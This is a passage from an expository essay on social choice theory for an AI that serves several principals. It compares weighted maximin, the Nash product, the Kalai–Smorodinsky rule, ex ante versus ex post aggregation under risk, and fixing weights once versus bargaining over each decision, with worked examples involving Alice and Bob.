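Weighted maximin can select any Pareto optimal point where both utilities are positive. Suppose the AI maximizes the smaller of w1·u1 and w2·u2, and we want it to choose such a point, (t1, t2). Setting w1 = 1/t1 and w2 = 1/t2 gives this point a score of 1. Any other point that scored at least 1 would give Alice at least t1 and Bob at least t2, which is impossible because (t1, t2) is Pareto optimal. The AI therefore chooses (t1, t2). This works even where the Pareto frontier bends inward, because the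 level curves are L-shaped and their corners can still touch the frontier there.

Engineers call this method Chebyshev scalarization and usually write it as minimizing the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) notes that this method can find every Pareto optimal solution, which scalarizations in general are not guaranteed to do. For some weights, points tie for the best score, and one of them may be wasteful. With equal weights, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) both score 0.5, although the second would help Bob without hurting Alice. *Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022) points out that when only one point has the best score, it is always Pareto optimal. The AI can break ties by raising the lowest utility first, then the second lowest, and so on, a procedure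 called leximin.

The sharp corner is awkward for methods that improve a solution in small steps, so researchers often round it off. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for training AI agents to allocate resources under different priorities, compares several scalarizations and finds the rounded version the most robust when the frontier bends strongly inward. This version requires the best achievable value of each objective, which the agent doesn't have at the start, so the paper uses an estimate that is updated during training.

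Weighted maximin can reach every point, but this is a limited advantage because someone has to set the weights that select a particular compromise, which is almost the same as choosing that compromise directly.

### Common scales and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Multiplying all of Bob's utilities in the one-unit example by 4 leaves his preferences unchanged, but both people now get 4 units of utility from the whole resource, so every α above zero gives an even split. Alice's share falls from 80% to 50% at α = 0.5 and rises from 33% to 50% at α = 2. Only the Nash product's split stays the same. Multiplying someone's utility by c multiplies their term in the formula by c^(1−α), which has the same effect as changing their weight. That factor equals 1 for every c only when α = 1, which is the Nash product. To use any other member of the family, including the plain sum and maximin, someone has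 to put the principals' utilities on a common scale.

Chen and Hooker count this invariance against the Nash product, because it arguably excludes the comparisons between people needed to assess fairness. Their objection is a good one when the utilities can be compared between people. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives the example of kidney transplants, where planners measure each patient's benefit in quality-adjusted life years. If a transplant would give Alice four such years and Bob one, a rule that ignores the difference leaves out important information. But if the utilities come only from each person's choices between gambles, the ratio of 4 to 1 reflects an arbitrary choice of unit, and an AI using any α other than the Nash product's would be acting on that choice.

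Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative to the Nash product also avoids the choice of unit. It measures each person's gain as a fraction of the most they could gain, gives everyone the same fraction, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Doubling Bob's utilities doubles both his gain and his maximum, so the fraction stays the same. In the one-unit example, Alice and Bob each get half the resource, and so half their maximum gain. Some papers, including *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale*, identify this rule with the limit of large α, which is maximin. That is correct only if the principals' maximum gains are equal. In the example they differ, and maximin would give Alice 20% of the resource instead of 50%.

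Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's contraction independence with monotonicity. Under this condition, if Alice's maximum stays the same and the AI can now give Bob at least as much as before at every level of utility for Alice, Bob shouldn't end up worse off. The Nash product violates this condition. It selects C from the menu of A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.55, 0.55), with lotteries allowed. Suppose the AI then finds a way to make Alice's favorite worth 0.5 to Bob, so that A becomes (1, 0.5). Bob could now have more than before at every level of utility for Alice above zero, but the Nash product selects the improved A, and his utility falls from 0.55 to 0.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them 2/3 on the new menu.

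That rule also has a weakness, because options the AI doesn't choose can affect the outcome. If A disappears from the original menu, Alice's maximum falls from 1 to 0.55 while Bob's stays at 1. The AI then chooses C with 69% probability and B otherwise, so on average Alice gets 0.38 and Bob gets 0.69. Alice therefore has a reason to keep A available, or to make the AI believe it is.

With three or more principals, equal fractions can also waste resources. In the earlier example, the AI can give Alice up to $100 and separately splits another $100 between Bob and Carol. With linear utilities, Bob and Carol can't both get more than half of their maximum, so equal fractions would leave Alice with $50 and waste the other $50. In 1983, Haruo Imai proposed fixing this by applying leximin to the fractions. The AI raises the lowest fraction as far as it can and then the next lowest, so Alice gets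 her whole $100.

### The price of fairness

Moving from the sum to another aggregator usually lowers total utility. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, call the percentage lost the price of fairness and ask how large it can get. They assume that the feasible set is convex and that each of n principals could get at most 1 and at least 0. The loss is then never more than

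1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the Nash product, and
1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin.

| Principals | Largest loss, Nash product | Largest loss, maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

When each person's maximum utility is 1, maximin for two people is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Its worst case is the menu with the improved A, where the total falls by 11.1%, from 1.5 to 1.33. The Nash product loses nothing on that menu. The bound on its loss is exact only when n is a square number, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* lowers it for two principals to (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%. In the case that reaches this limit, maximizing the sum gives Alice 1 and Bob 0.27, while maximizing the Nash product gives Alice 0.68 and nearly doubles Bob's utility to 0.5.

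The loss grows with the number of principals because some may need far more resources than others for the same utility. Bertsimas and colleagues show this with a communication network, but the same applies to computing jobs. Suppose nine people share three machines. Three have small jobs, each needing a different machine, and six have large jobs that need all three machines at once. Each person's utility is the fraction of time their job runs. Maximizing the sum of utilities means running the small jobs all the time and never running the large ones, for a total of 3. Maximizing the Nash product means running each small job a third of the time and each large job a ninth of the time. The total is then 1.67, a loss of 44%, which is the largest possible for nine people.

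Losses can be larger when the maximums differ. The 2012 paper by the same researchers gives a bound for the whole α family. For two people whose maximums differ by a factor of 4, the bound is 15% for α = 0.5, 37.5% for α = 1 and 50% for α = 2. The losses in the one-unit example equal these bounds, so no convex problem of this kind could lose more at those values of α. For maximin the bound is 60.5%, slightly above the 60% loss in the example.

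With n equally weighted principals, the Nash product loses at most 1 − 1/n of the highest possible total, or half for two people, however unequal their maximums are. This is because it gives each principal at least 1/n of their maximum, and no outcome can total more than the sum of the maximums. Maximin on the original scales has no such limit, and it lost 99.8% of the total when Alice could get 1,000 and Bob 1.

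These percentages compare each rule with an outcome that the principals might never accept. For example, researchers have published many air traffic schedules that would minimize the total cost of delays, which was about $10 billion in the United States in the year to September 2008. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the great majority of these schedules never went into use, apparently because they would have left some airlines worse off than the existing system did.

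## Applying the concave function before or after chance is resolved

When chance affects the outcome, an AI can apply a concave aggregator at two points. In what economists call the ex ante approach, it works out each principal's expected utility and then combines those numbers. In the ex post approach, it combines the principals' utilities for each possible result and then averages over the results. The order can reverse the AI's choice when the aggregator is concave, but it makes no difference to a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

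Suppose Alice and Bob have linear utilities and would get nothing without an agreement. Option S gives each of them 50 units for certain. Under option T, a fair coin toss decides which of them gets 104 units and which gets nothing. Both prefer T, because it gives each of them an expected 52 units.

Under the ex ante approach, the Nash product is 52 · 52 = 2,704 for T and 50 · 50 = 2,500 for S, so the AI tosses the coin. Under the ex post approach, T scores 104 · 0 = 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the AI chooses S even though both principals prefer T. A bigger prize wouldn't change this, because the loser would still get zero. An ex post AI that adds square roots would toss the coin, but only if the prize were more than 200 units, so that each principal expected more than twice what S would give them.

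### What AI researchers do

The same choice comes up in reinforcement learning, which trains AI agents through rewards. Researchers in that field call the ex ante objective "scalarised expected returns" and the ex post objective "expected scalarised returns". *MOMAland* (2024), a set of test environments for agents with several goals, recommends the ex ante objective when users care about results over many runs and the ex post objective when they care about each run.

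Repetition brings the two closer. Suppose the AI must pick the same option, S or T, in every round, and it applies the square roots to each person's total. The ex post AI picks S if there are at most seven rounds and T if there are more, because over eight or more rounds luck evens out enough for the extra four units to matter more.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, chose the ex post order. In their example, one policy gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another gives each of them slightly less than 0.5 for certain. They prefer the second because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run. This choice makes the AI's problem harder. They prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best average Nash product, on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP. An algorithm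 that could do so could also solve a problem of dividing indivisible goods that is known to be hard, by handing out one item at each step. Efficient methods do exist for the ex ante product, at least when the problem is small enough to list every situation. An ex post AI also has to remember what each person has already received. For example, an assistant that buys dessert for a household needs to know who got their favorite last week.

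Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite side, holding that only the ex ante order can guarantee fair treatment because the aggregator is nonlinear. But nonlinearity only explains why the two orders differ, and it doesn't favor either. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also work ex ante and find that policies become fairer when they randomize or depend on past rewards. In theory, randomizing is enough under this approach. For example, a weekly lottery for who chooses dessert gives everyone the same expected share as taking turns.

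### Preferring a lottery to each of its prizes

The ex ante product also ranks T above both of T's own prizes. Giving all 104 units to either Alice or Bob with certainty scores zero, while the toss scores 2,704. The same objective led Dai's merged AI to toss a coin between paperclips and staples.

The independence axiom forbids this. It requires that if A is at least as good as B, then for any C and any probability p, getting A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as getting B with probability p and C otherwise. Let A be "Alice gets everything", let B and C both be "Bob gets everything", and let p be 1/2. The first gamble is the coin toss, and the second gives Bob everything for certain. Since A and B tie at zero, independence requires the two gambles to tie as well.

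The economist Peter Diamond thought the axiom was wrong about such cases. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes the example he used in 1967 to object to Harsanyi's theorem. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, and it is indifferent about which of them gets the good. The axiom implies that it should also be indifferent between giving the good to the first citizen and tossing a coin. Many people would prefer the toss because it gives both citizens a fair chance. An AI that maximizes the ex ante product would also prefer the toss. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that giving deliberate randomization a moral role leads to very counterintuitive policies.

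Epstein and Segal examine what follows if we accept Diamond's view. They replace independence with two conditions on options between which society is indifferent. Mixing two such options with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 must be as good as mixing them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and if two people disagree about which option is better, a fair coin toss between the options must be better than either. Together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, these conditions imply that society maximizes a quadratic function of expected utilities. The equally weighted Nash product for two people has that form. With three people the product is cubic, so it violates the first condition, though maximizing it still favors coin tosses of the kind Diamond had in mind.

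Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend Diamond's preference by suggesting that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. In Alice's and Bob's utilities, such a chance is by definition worth exactly half as much, so any extra value would have to come from the AI's objective.

### A couple choosing where to live

Scott Garrabrant, who has argued that agents should often maximize products instead of sums, illustrates his rejection of the independence axiom with a married couple. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which would be far better for him than Boston and about as good as Boston for Alice. They agree to move to California if he gets the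 offer. If he doesn't, they will move to Atlanta, because the plan already gives Bob's wishes so much weight through the likely move to California.

The utilities in this table fit the story.

| Choice | Alice | Bob | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.84 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

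Boston beats Atlanta, but mixing an 80% chance of California into both reverses the order. Under independence, no such mixture could do that.

If the couple choose the plan with Atlanta and the job falls through, they could lose money by comparing the two cities afresh. They would then accept an offer to switch to Boston for a penny, paying for a city they could have had for free by choosing the other plan. Garrabrant replies that they don't want to switch, because they still care about the possibility in which Bob got California, even though it didn't happen, and so they follow the policy they chose at the outset. He also thinks they should choose Atlanta even if they had never discussed it, provided they would have agreed on it had they thought ahead.

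Readers raised several objections, including that both Alice and Bob could be better off than under the plan with Atlanta if Bob paid Alice enough to make up for moving to Boston. Garrabrant agrees that they should maximize a sum if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate, but says he picked a decision about the rest of their lives because money might not make up for it. Another reader would put more effort into helping whoever had bad luck. Without the job, Bob is the unlucky one, so the couple would move to Boston and independence would still hold.

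A third objection is that the chance event belongs in the outcome. "Atlanta after Bob missed out on a job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" are then different outcomes, and an ordinary utility function can rank them differently against Boston. But the description of the outcome also has to include how likely the job offer was. With the utilities in the table, the couple should fall back on Atlanta if the chance of an offer was above 1/9, and on Boston if it was lower. *On The Independence Axiom*, a blog post in favor of dropping the axiom, argues that with descriptions this detailed, no behavior could ever violate independence.

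### Keeping to the plan

The couple's defense depends on their sticking to the plan. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and, at every point, considers only what can still happen. An AI that maximizes the ex ante product therefore has to give up one of these two habits. *On The Independence Axiom* recommends what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice: make the best overall plan at the start and follow it, even where it has come to look bad. Under the alternative, sophisticated choice, the agent predicts what it will want later and plans around that. A sophisticated couple would foresee that they will want Boston, so they would settle for a product of 8.6 instead of 9.84. The post first presented both methods as safe from exploitation, but it now includes a correction from the philosopher Elliott Thornley,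 who pointed out that sophisticated agents can still pay for something they could have kept for free.

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that an AI that considers only what can still happen can make choices that are each right by its own standard but together leave everyone with worse prospects. His argument applies to S and T. Suppose the coin lands before the AI decides anything. If it lands heads, the AI can give both principals 50 units each or give Alice 104 and Bob nothing. No uncertainty remains, so the ex ante product is 2,500 for the first option and 0 for the second, and the AI splits the units. If the coin lands tails, the AI splits them for the same reason. Alice and Bob therefore get 50 units each either way, although before the toss each would have expected 52 from a plan to give all 104 units to the winner.

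People usually prefer the ex ante approach to the ex post one because, in a single choice, it never picks an option that gives everyone lower expected utility than an available alternative. Gustafsson proves that it can do this over a sequence of choices, whichever strictly concave function the AI applies to expected utilities before adding them up. In his view, the ex ante approach therefore loses its advantage.

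With Diamond's indivisible good, the AI might never hand it over. Suppose Alice wins the coin toss. Giving her the good now makes the product of expected utilities zero, while another toss gives both people an even chance and a product of 0.25, so the AI tosses again. Epstein and Segal answered that decisions can depend on the past, with expected utilities calculated at only one relevant time, so a single toss is enough.

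Gustafsson considers a resolute version of this kind and finds two faults with it. First, the starting point seems arbitrary. We could start from the agent's first decision, but then two agents who decide at different stages can jointly make everyone's prospects worse. We could start from the beginning of time, but people who might never have existed had no expected well-being then. Second, after the coin has landed heads, the resolute AI knowingly takes 50 units from Bob to give Alice 54 more, which is odd if the concave function was meant to favor whoever has less.

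The first fault is less serious for an AI that serves a fixed group of principals, because the date they agreed to use it is a natural starting point. The second is a real disadvantage, though Bob accepted it in advance to get a better chance. Bradley and Stefánsson also argue that someone who values chances for their own sake can have good reason to look back at the chances people had.

Ordinary people don't seem to follow either approach throughout. In a laboratory experiment in *When Fairness Isn't Fair*, the most common pattern was to choose equal chances beforehand and then switch to equal outcomes once the uncertainty was gone. For example, someone might give household B all ten blue lottery tickets so that its chance of a prize matches household A's. After learning that the winning ticket is blue, most people would rather divide the blue tickets equally between the two. The researchers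 tested whether the switch was a failure of self-control by looking at whether people wanted to commit in advance and what they planned to do later. The results strongly supported the view that people are consistent over time and reject purely forward-looking choice. So a principal who asks for a fair lottery may not want the AI to stick to the result.

### Overruling both principals

An ex post AI has none of these problems with plans. It gives every final outcome a score and maximizes the average score, so it obeys the expected-utility axioms. It prefers S to T both before and after the toss. But it refuses a toss that both Alice and Bob want.

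In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) argues that this drawback is smaller than it looks. In one example, Ann and Bob can each have 2 for certain, or a coin toss can give one of them 4 and the other nothing. Both are indifferent between the two options. If they knew how the coin would land, they would disagree, because the toss would be better for one and worse for the other. They agree only because they lack this information. Economists normally give more weight to informed preferences than to uninformed ones, so Fleurbaey sides with the informed preferences of whoever would lose. The evaluator doesn't need to know who that is, since one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0 either way.

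The same argument supports S over T. Alice and Bob agree on T, but one of them will lose 50 units by it. Both know this, however, and still prefer the toss. The only thing they don't know is which of them will lose, and accepting a risk always means acting without that kind of knowledge. Fleurbaey admits that someone who believes in genuine chance would not describe the situation before the toss as ignorance. Bob's consent may not settle the matter if he needs the 50 units to survive, but overruling both principals is hard to defend if the units are computing time.

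Fleurbaey also argues against the ex ante approach. Suppose the climate is about to change so that either the far north and south gain and the tropics suffer, or the reverse. Both results are much worse overall than no change. If nobody's expected utility falls, because everyone might turn out to be a winner, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless while knowing that the result will be a disaster. The ex ante product likewise ranks T above S, even though it ranks both possible results of T below S.

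He is just as critical of the usual ex post formula, which adds up a concave function of everyone's final utility. In option J, a single coin flip gives both principals 104 units each or leaves both with nothing. Both prefer J to S, but an AI that maximizes the expected sum of square roots still refuses it. Concern about inequality can't justify the refusal, because J always leaves the two principals with equal amounts.

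Fleurbaey's remedy is to replace each possible result with an equal distribution that the AI considers equally good, and then average those equal levels. If the AI adds square roots, 104 units for Alice and none for Bob is as good as 26 for each, because √26 + √26 = √104.

| What the AI maximizes | S: 50 each | T: one gets 104 | J: both get 104 or neither does | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product of expected utilities | 2,500 | 2,704 | 2,704 | T or J |
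| Average sum of square roots | 14.1 | 10.2 | 10.2 | S |
| Average equal level, from square roots | 50 | 26 | 52 | J |
| Average Nash product | 2,500 | 0 | 5,408 | J |

An AI that averages equal levels accepts the shared risk, as both principals wish, and rejects only the one that produces inequality.

Averaging the plain product, as in the last row of the table, makes the AI reckless with shared risks. It would accept J even if the prize were only 71 units each, or 35.5 on average, when both principals would rather have their 50. Averaging the sum of logarithms makes the AI too cautious. It would turn down J however large the prize, because the logarithm falls without limit as a utility approaches zero. Fan and colleagues use the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product. This is the equal level that corresponds to logarithms, so averaging it makes the AI treat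 shared risks as Alice and Bob do. All three versions lead to the same choice under the ex ante approach, but their choices can differ under the ex post approach, so an instruction to "maximize the Nash product" must also specify which version to average.

Fleurbaey's remedy has its own drawback, which is that whether one person may take a risk can depend on how much an unaffected person has. Suppose Alice can choose between 50 units for certain and a coin toss for 104 or nothing, and her choice doesn't affect Bob. With equal levels based on square roots, the AI lets her take the toss only if Bob has less than about a quarter of a unit. His wealth matters because it changes how much inequality her gamble creates. Fleurbaey worries that for the same reason the well-being of people long dead could affect decisions about future risks. The problem is hard to avoid, because he proves that an evaluator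 must maximize a weighted sum of expected utilities if it never prefers a prospect that turns out worse whatever happens, and also respects the wishes of any group that shares a risk equally while everyone else is unaffected and faces no risk.

Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) say that anyone who wants more equality than Harsanyi's theorem allows must choose "between irrationality and paternalism". "Irrationality" seems too harsh for an AI that keeps to its plans. It fits better for an AI that applies the function ex ante and then reconsiders, since that AI can leave both Alice and Bob worse off by their own standards.

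### What a designer has to specify

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a rule must be utilitarian if it always picks Pareto optimal outcomes and satisfies a linearity condition about whether the evaluation takes place before or after uncertainty is resolved. The instructions for an AI that doesn't maximize a weighted sum should therefore say whether it applies the concave function before or after chance is resolved. If it applies the function before, the instructions should also say whether it keeps to its plan once the result is known.

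The table shows what happens when the AI can choose between S and T before the toss and can still split 100 units evenly afterward.

| Type of AI | Choice before the toss | Action after the toss | Each principal's expected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, keeps to its plan | T | Gives the winner 104 | 52 |
| Ex ante, reconsiders | T | Gives each 50 | 50 |
| Ex post | S | No toss | 50 |

The AI that reconsiders tosses the coin and then ignores the result, so Alice and Bob gain nothing from its willingness to toss it. If they understand how the AI works, they won't trust its offer to do so. The AI also has a reason to avoid learning the result until it has handed over the units. Bradley and Stefánsson note that people who like to randomize can be averse to information in this way.

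Telling the AI to keep its promises may not be enough. Whoever loses the toss will ask it to reconsider, and if the AI applies its aggregator again, the result will favor the loser's request. If the developers replace the model between the toss and the payment, the new model may calculate expected utilities from the day it started work, when Bob no longer has a chance of winning. So the designer has to fix the date from which expected utilities are calculated and pass that date and a record of the plan to any successor. A single prize has a simpler solution, because before the toss the AI can transfer the 104 units to an account that pays the winner automatically.

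## Agreeing on weights once or bargaining over each decision

An AI that serves Alice and Bob for years can seek a compromise on each decision as it comes up, or it can agree on terms with them once and apply those terms from then on. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that compromising on each decision separately misses gains that both principals could have had, and that fixing the weights in advance avoids this loss.

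### What separate bargains waste

Suppose the AI will face one of two equally likely situations, and in either one it will have one unit of a resource to give out between Alice and Bob. In Alice's situation, the unit is worth 10 to her and 1 to Bob, and in Bob's situation these values are reversed. Their utilities are linear in the resource, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

If the AI waits to see which situation it is in and then maximizes the Nash product, it splits the unit equally, because the product ignores differences of scale. Alice gets 5 in her situation and 0.5 in Bob's, so she and Bob each expect 2.75 beforehand. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same result. An AI with equal fixed weights instead gives the whole unit to whoever gets more out of it, so each principal expects 5.

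The waste arises because the implied weights change between the two situations. At the even split in Alice's situation, the Nash product gives a unit of Bob's utility ten times the weight of a unit of hers, and in Bob's situation the weights are reversed. So the AI does not move a tenth of the resource from Bob to Alice in her situation, which would raise her utility by 1 and lower Bob's by 0.1, and it does not make the corresponding move to Bob in his. Making both moves would raise each person's expected utility by 0.45.

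In Armstrong's example, two people are about to divide a few euros, and a coin toss will decide which of them could also have an aircraft carrier. If they apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule after the toss, the winner gets a 50% chance of the carrier and the other gets a 50% chance of three euros. Before the toss, each therefore has a 25% chance of a carrier. If they had agreed beforehand that the winner would take the carrier, each would have had a 50% chance.

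He proves a general result in both directions. Suppose an AI uses the same positive weights in every situation. Any plan that gave both principals more expected utility would also have a higher weighted sum on average. No such plan exists, because the AI already gets the highest possible sum in each situation.

Conversely, any Pareto optimal plan maximizes a weighted sum of utilities in every situation it covers, with weights that stay the same across situations. Because the AI may randomize, some weights make the plan the best one overall. If the plan fell short of the highest sum under those weights in one situation, the AI could improve the total by changing only what it does there, so the plan would not be the best overall.

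The result also holds for a series of decisions, as long as the outcome of one doesn't affect what another is worth. Armstrong's exception is a pair of games, the first with a left shoe as its prize and the second with a right shoe.

Alice and Bob don't have to choose the weights very precisely here. Any weight for Alice between 1/11 and 10/11 leads to the plan that gives each of them 5.

### Whether this is an argument about weights

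Critics of Armstrong's argument replied that he had not shown a flaw in Nash's rule. Once everyone knows that it is Alice's situation, an even split is Pareto optimal, since neither person can gain unless the other loses. The split looks wasteful only when judged from before anyone knew. The critics also noted that every efficient bargain maximizes some weighted sum. In their view, Armstrong was really asking people to choose the weights before they learn which situation they are in, and then stick to them.

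The example supports the critics, because an AI that applies the Nash product once, to the expected utilities of whole plans, picks the same plan as equal weights do. That plan has a product of 25, whereas separate bargains have a product of about 7.6. Armstrong conceded that the weights have to come from somewhere, and that the parties may as well choose them with Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's, because they only have to do it once. His point still matters to designers, since it would be natural to build an AI that looks for a fair compromise in each request as it arrives.

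One critic found it puzzling that anyone would stick to the weights after learning more. Sticking to them has some advantages, since people who keep changing course achieve less than people who don't, and fixed weights still let the AI use new information to choose its actions. But people invented fairness so that they could work together despite different aims. If new information leaves one of them with no reason to cooperate except an old promise, a new bargain may help them work together better.

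Sometimes, if two sides wait to bargain, one may no longer have a reason to agree. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, considers agreements that two great powers might make before AI becomes far more capable than people. In its example, each side has an even chance of gaining a lead so large that it could take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If utility is the logarithm of resources, each side values this gamble the same as 100 units for certain, so both would much rather agree on 5,000 each. Once one side's chance of winning rises above about 92%, it prefers the gamble to an even split, and after it has won, it has nothing to gain from any split.

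This deal depends on curved utilities. Two powers with linear utility would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to share. Alice and Bob have linear utilities, but their deal works because each can give up resources in a situation where they are worth 1 in exchange for resources in a situation where they are worth 10. Forethought treats such exchanges as a separate kind of agreement, but they too become impossible once people know which situation has occurred.

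A drawback of early agreements is that the parties sign them before they have thought much about what they want. Forethought cautiously favors allowing some of these deals, with safeguards, and suggests making deals between states more modest by giving them an expiry date or limiting them to certain resources.

### Setting the weights by power

In *Gains from trade* (2013), Armstrong later proposed a way to choose the weights. He rescales each party's utility so that 0 is what it would have without a deal and 1 is what it would have if it also controlled all of the other party's decisions. The parties then maximize the sum of these rescaled utilities.

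Armstrong intended the rule to favor the powerful. He imagines a republic that spans the galaxy meeting a slug that may own one leaf. The rule rescales what each would gain by controlling the other to one unit. The republic would gain almost nothing, so the rule multiplies its utilities by an enormous number, while shrinking the slug's gain of a galaxy to the same one unit. The sum therefore mostly reflects what the republic wants. Armstrong thinks a powerful party wouldn't accept anything else.

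He again argues for adding utilities on this scale by looking at what people can expect beforehand. If the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give both parties h, the highest sum must be at least 2h, so someone equally likely to be either party can expect at least h from maximizing the sum. For the same reason, he allows deals in which somebody loses. If a deal is worth 1/2 to one party and −1/4 to the other, and each is equally likely to be on either side of it, each can expect 1/8. Under a rule against losses, they would get nothing.

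Readers of the essay soon found odd results. Suppose Alice and Bob own one unit each, and Alice's utility is linear. Bob's is linear for his first unit, but the next 0.9 units raise it only from 1 to 1.1, and any more add nothing. Because control over Alice's unit would gain him just 0.1, the rule multiplies his utilities by 10. Those 0.9 units now add slightly more to the sum if they go to Bob than if they go to Alice, so the AI gives him 1.9 of the two units, even though he gains little from the extra 0.9.

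Another reader questioned the assumption that people have no idea which side of a deal they will be on. Alice might know that she will meet either Carol, who has slightly more than she does, or Dave, who has almost nothing. If everyone's utility is linear, the party with more resources takes everything, so Alice is equally likely to lose everything or to gain very little. Armstrong answered that he had assumed complete ignorance, and that in this case Alice would prefer Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. This is a large concession because most principals know roughly how rich they are compared with the others.

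### Where one decision ends and the next begins

If separate bargains give different results from a single one, it matters what counts as a separate decision. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) study this problem for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as bargainers and weight each by the person's confidence in it.

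Their example is Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, under which the donation matters more, and a commonsense theory, under which the killing matters more.

| Jenny's options | Utilitarian theory | Commonsense theory |
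|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two decisions, maximizing the Nash product means tossing a fair coin for each. In each decision taken alone, the two theories rank the options in opposite orders, and the product doesn't reflect how much more is at stake for one theory than for the other. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected utility is 0 under each theory. If she treats them as one decision, with the disagreement point at −10 for each theory, she lets two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, which has a utility of 9 under each theory.

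Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a real problem for Nash's rule. Treating everything Jenny will ever do as one decision would be most accurate, but people have to divide their choices into manageable pieces. No division is uniquely right, so a usable rule should give much the same answer under many divisions. The weighted sum does, provided the choices are independent according to every theory. With equal weights, Jenny would pick the compromise even if she made the two decisions a year apart. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of the weighted sum is better than bargaining overall.

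An AI with several principals has the same difficulty. An office assistant that settles each conflict between Alice and Bob separately can't favor Alice on the deadline she cares about in exchange for favoring Bob on the budget. It could make that trade if it considered both conflicts together, but then somebody would have to decide which conflicts to group.

Armstrong's result suggests that the principals could bargain once over the whole plan and have the AI work out the weights implied by the plan they choose. The AI can then make each decision by maximizing the weighted sum, without having to settle where one decision ends and the next begins. It can do this even in situations nobody foresaw. The principals still need a rough forecast to bargain over the plan, and that forecast can greatly affect the weights.

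### Ties and coin-toss mergers

Suppose Alice's situation has a 95% probability instead of 50%. An AI with equal weights still gives the unit to whoever gets more out of it. Alice now expects 9.5 and Bob only 0.5, so Bob has reason to object.

A single Nash bargain over the whole plan takes this into account. Bob gets the unit in his own situation, which adds 0.05 · 10 = 0.5 to his expected utility. If Alice gets a share x in hers, the product is

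9.5x · (0.95(1 − x) + 0.5),

and it is highest when x is about 0.76.

| Method | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| A Nash bargain in each situation | 4.775 | 0.725 |
| Equal fixed weights | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| One Nash bargain over the whole plan | 7.25 | 0.725 |

With separate bargains, Alice and Bob each get half of their maximum, which is the least the Nash product guarantees. With a single bargain, Bob still gets half and only Alice gets more.

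If Alice and Bob would otherwise bargain over each decision separately, the outcome of those bargains should be the disagreement point. Maximizing the Nash product then gives Alice 63% of the unit in her situation. Her expected utility is about 6.01 and Bob's is about 0.85, so both gain by settling everything at once.

The plan in the table implies weights of 1 for Alice and 10 for Bob. In Alice's situation, giving her the unit adds 1 · 10 to the weighted sum and giving it to Bob adds 10 · 1, so the AI is indifferent among all ways of dividing it. If Alice's weight were slightly higher, she would get the whole unit there, and Bob would be back to 0.5. If it were slightly lower, Bob would get the unit in both situations, and Alice would expect nothing. Weights alone can't produce 7.25 and 0.725, so the principals also have to agree on how to break ties.

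Vladimir Slepnev, who has taken part in many online discussions of merging AIs, proposed a rule that works on any flat stretch with a corner at each end. The parties first agree on a point along the stretch. They then toss a coin, weighted according to where the point lies, to decide whether to build a maximizer that chooses one end or the other. Here the coin would give a 76% chance of an AI with weights of 1 to 5, which gives Alice the unit in her situation, and a 24% chance of an AI with weights of 1 to 20, which gives it to Bob. Before the toss, Alice expects 7.25 and Bob 0.725, as they agreed.

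Both of these AIs count Alice's utility and Bob's, and would look for good trades between the two people in decisions that nobody foresaw. That partly answers the complaint that a coin toss gives one party control for good. The answer is weaker when the principals have only one resource to divide, because the ends of the flat stretch then leave one of them with nothing.

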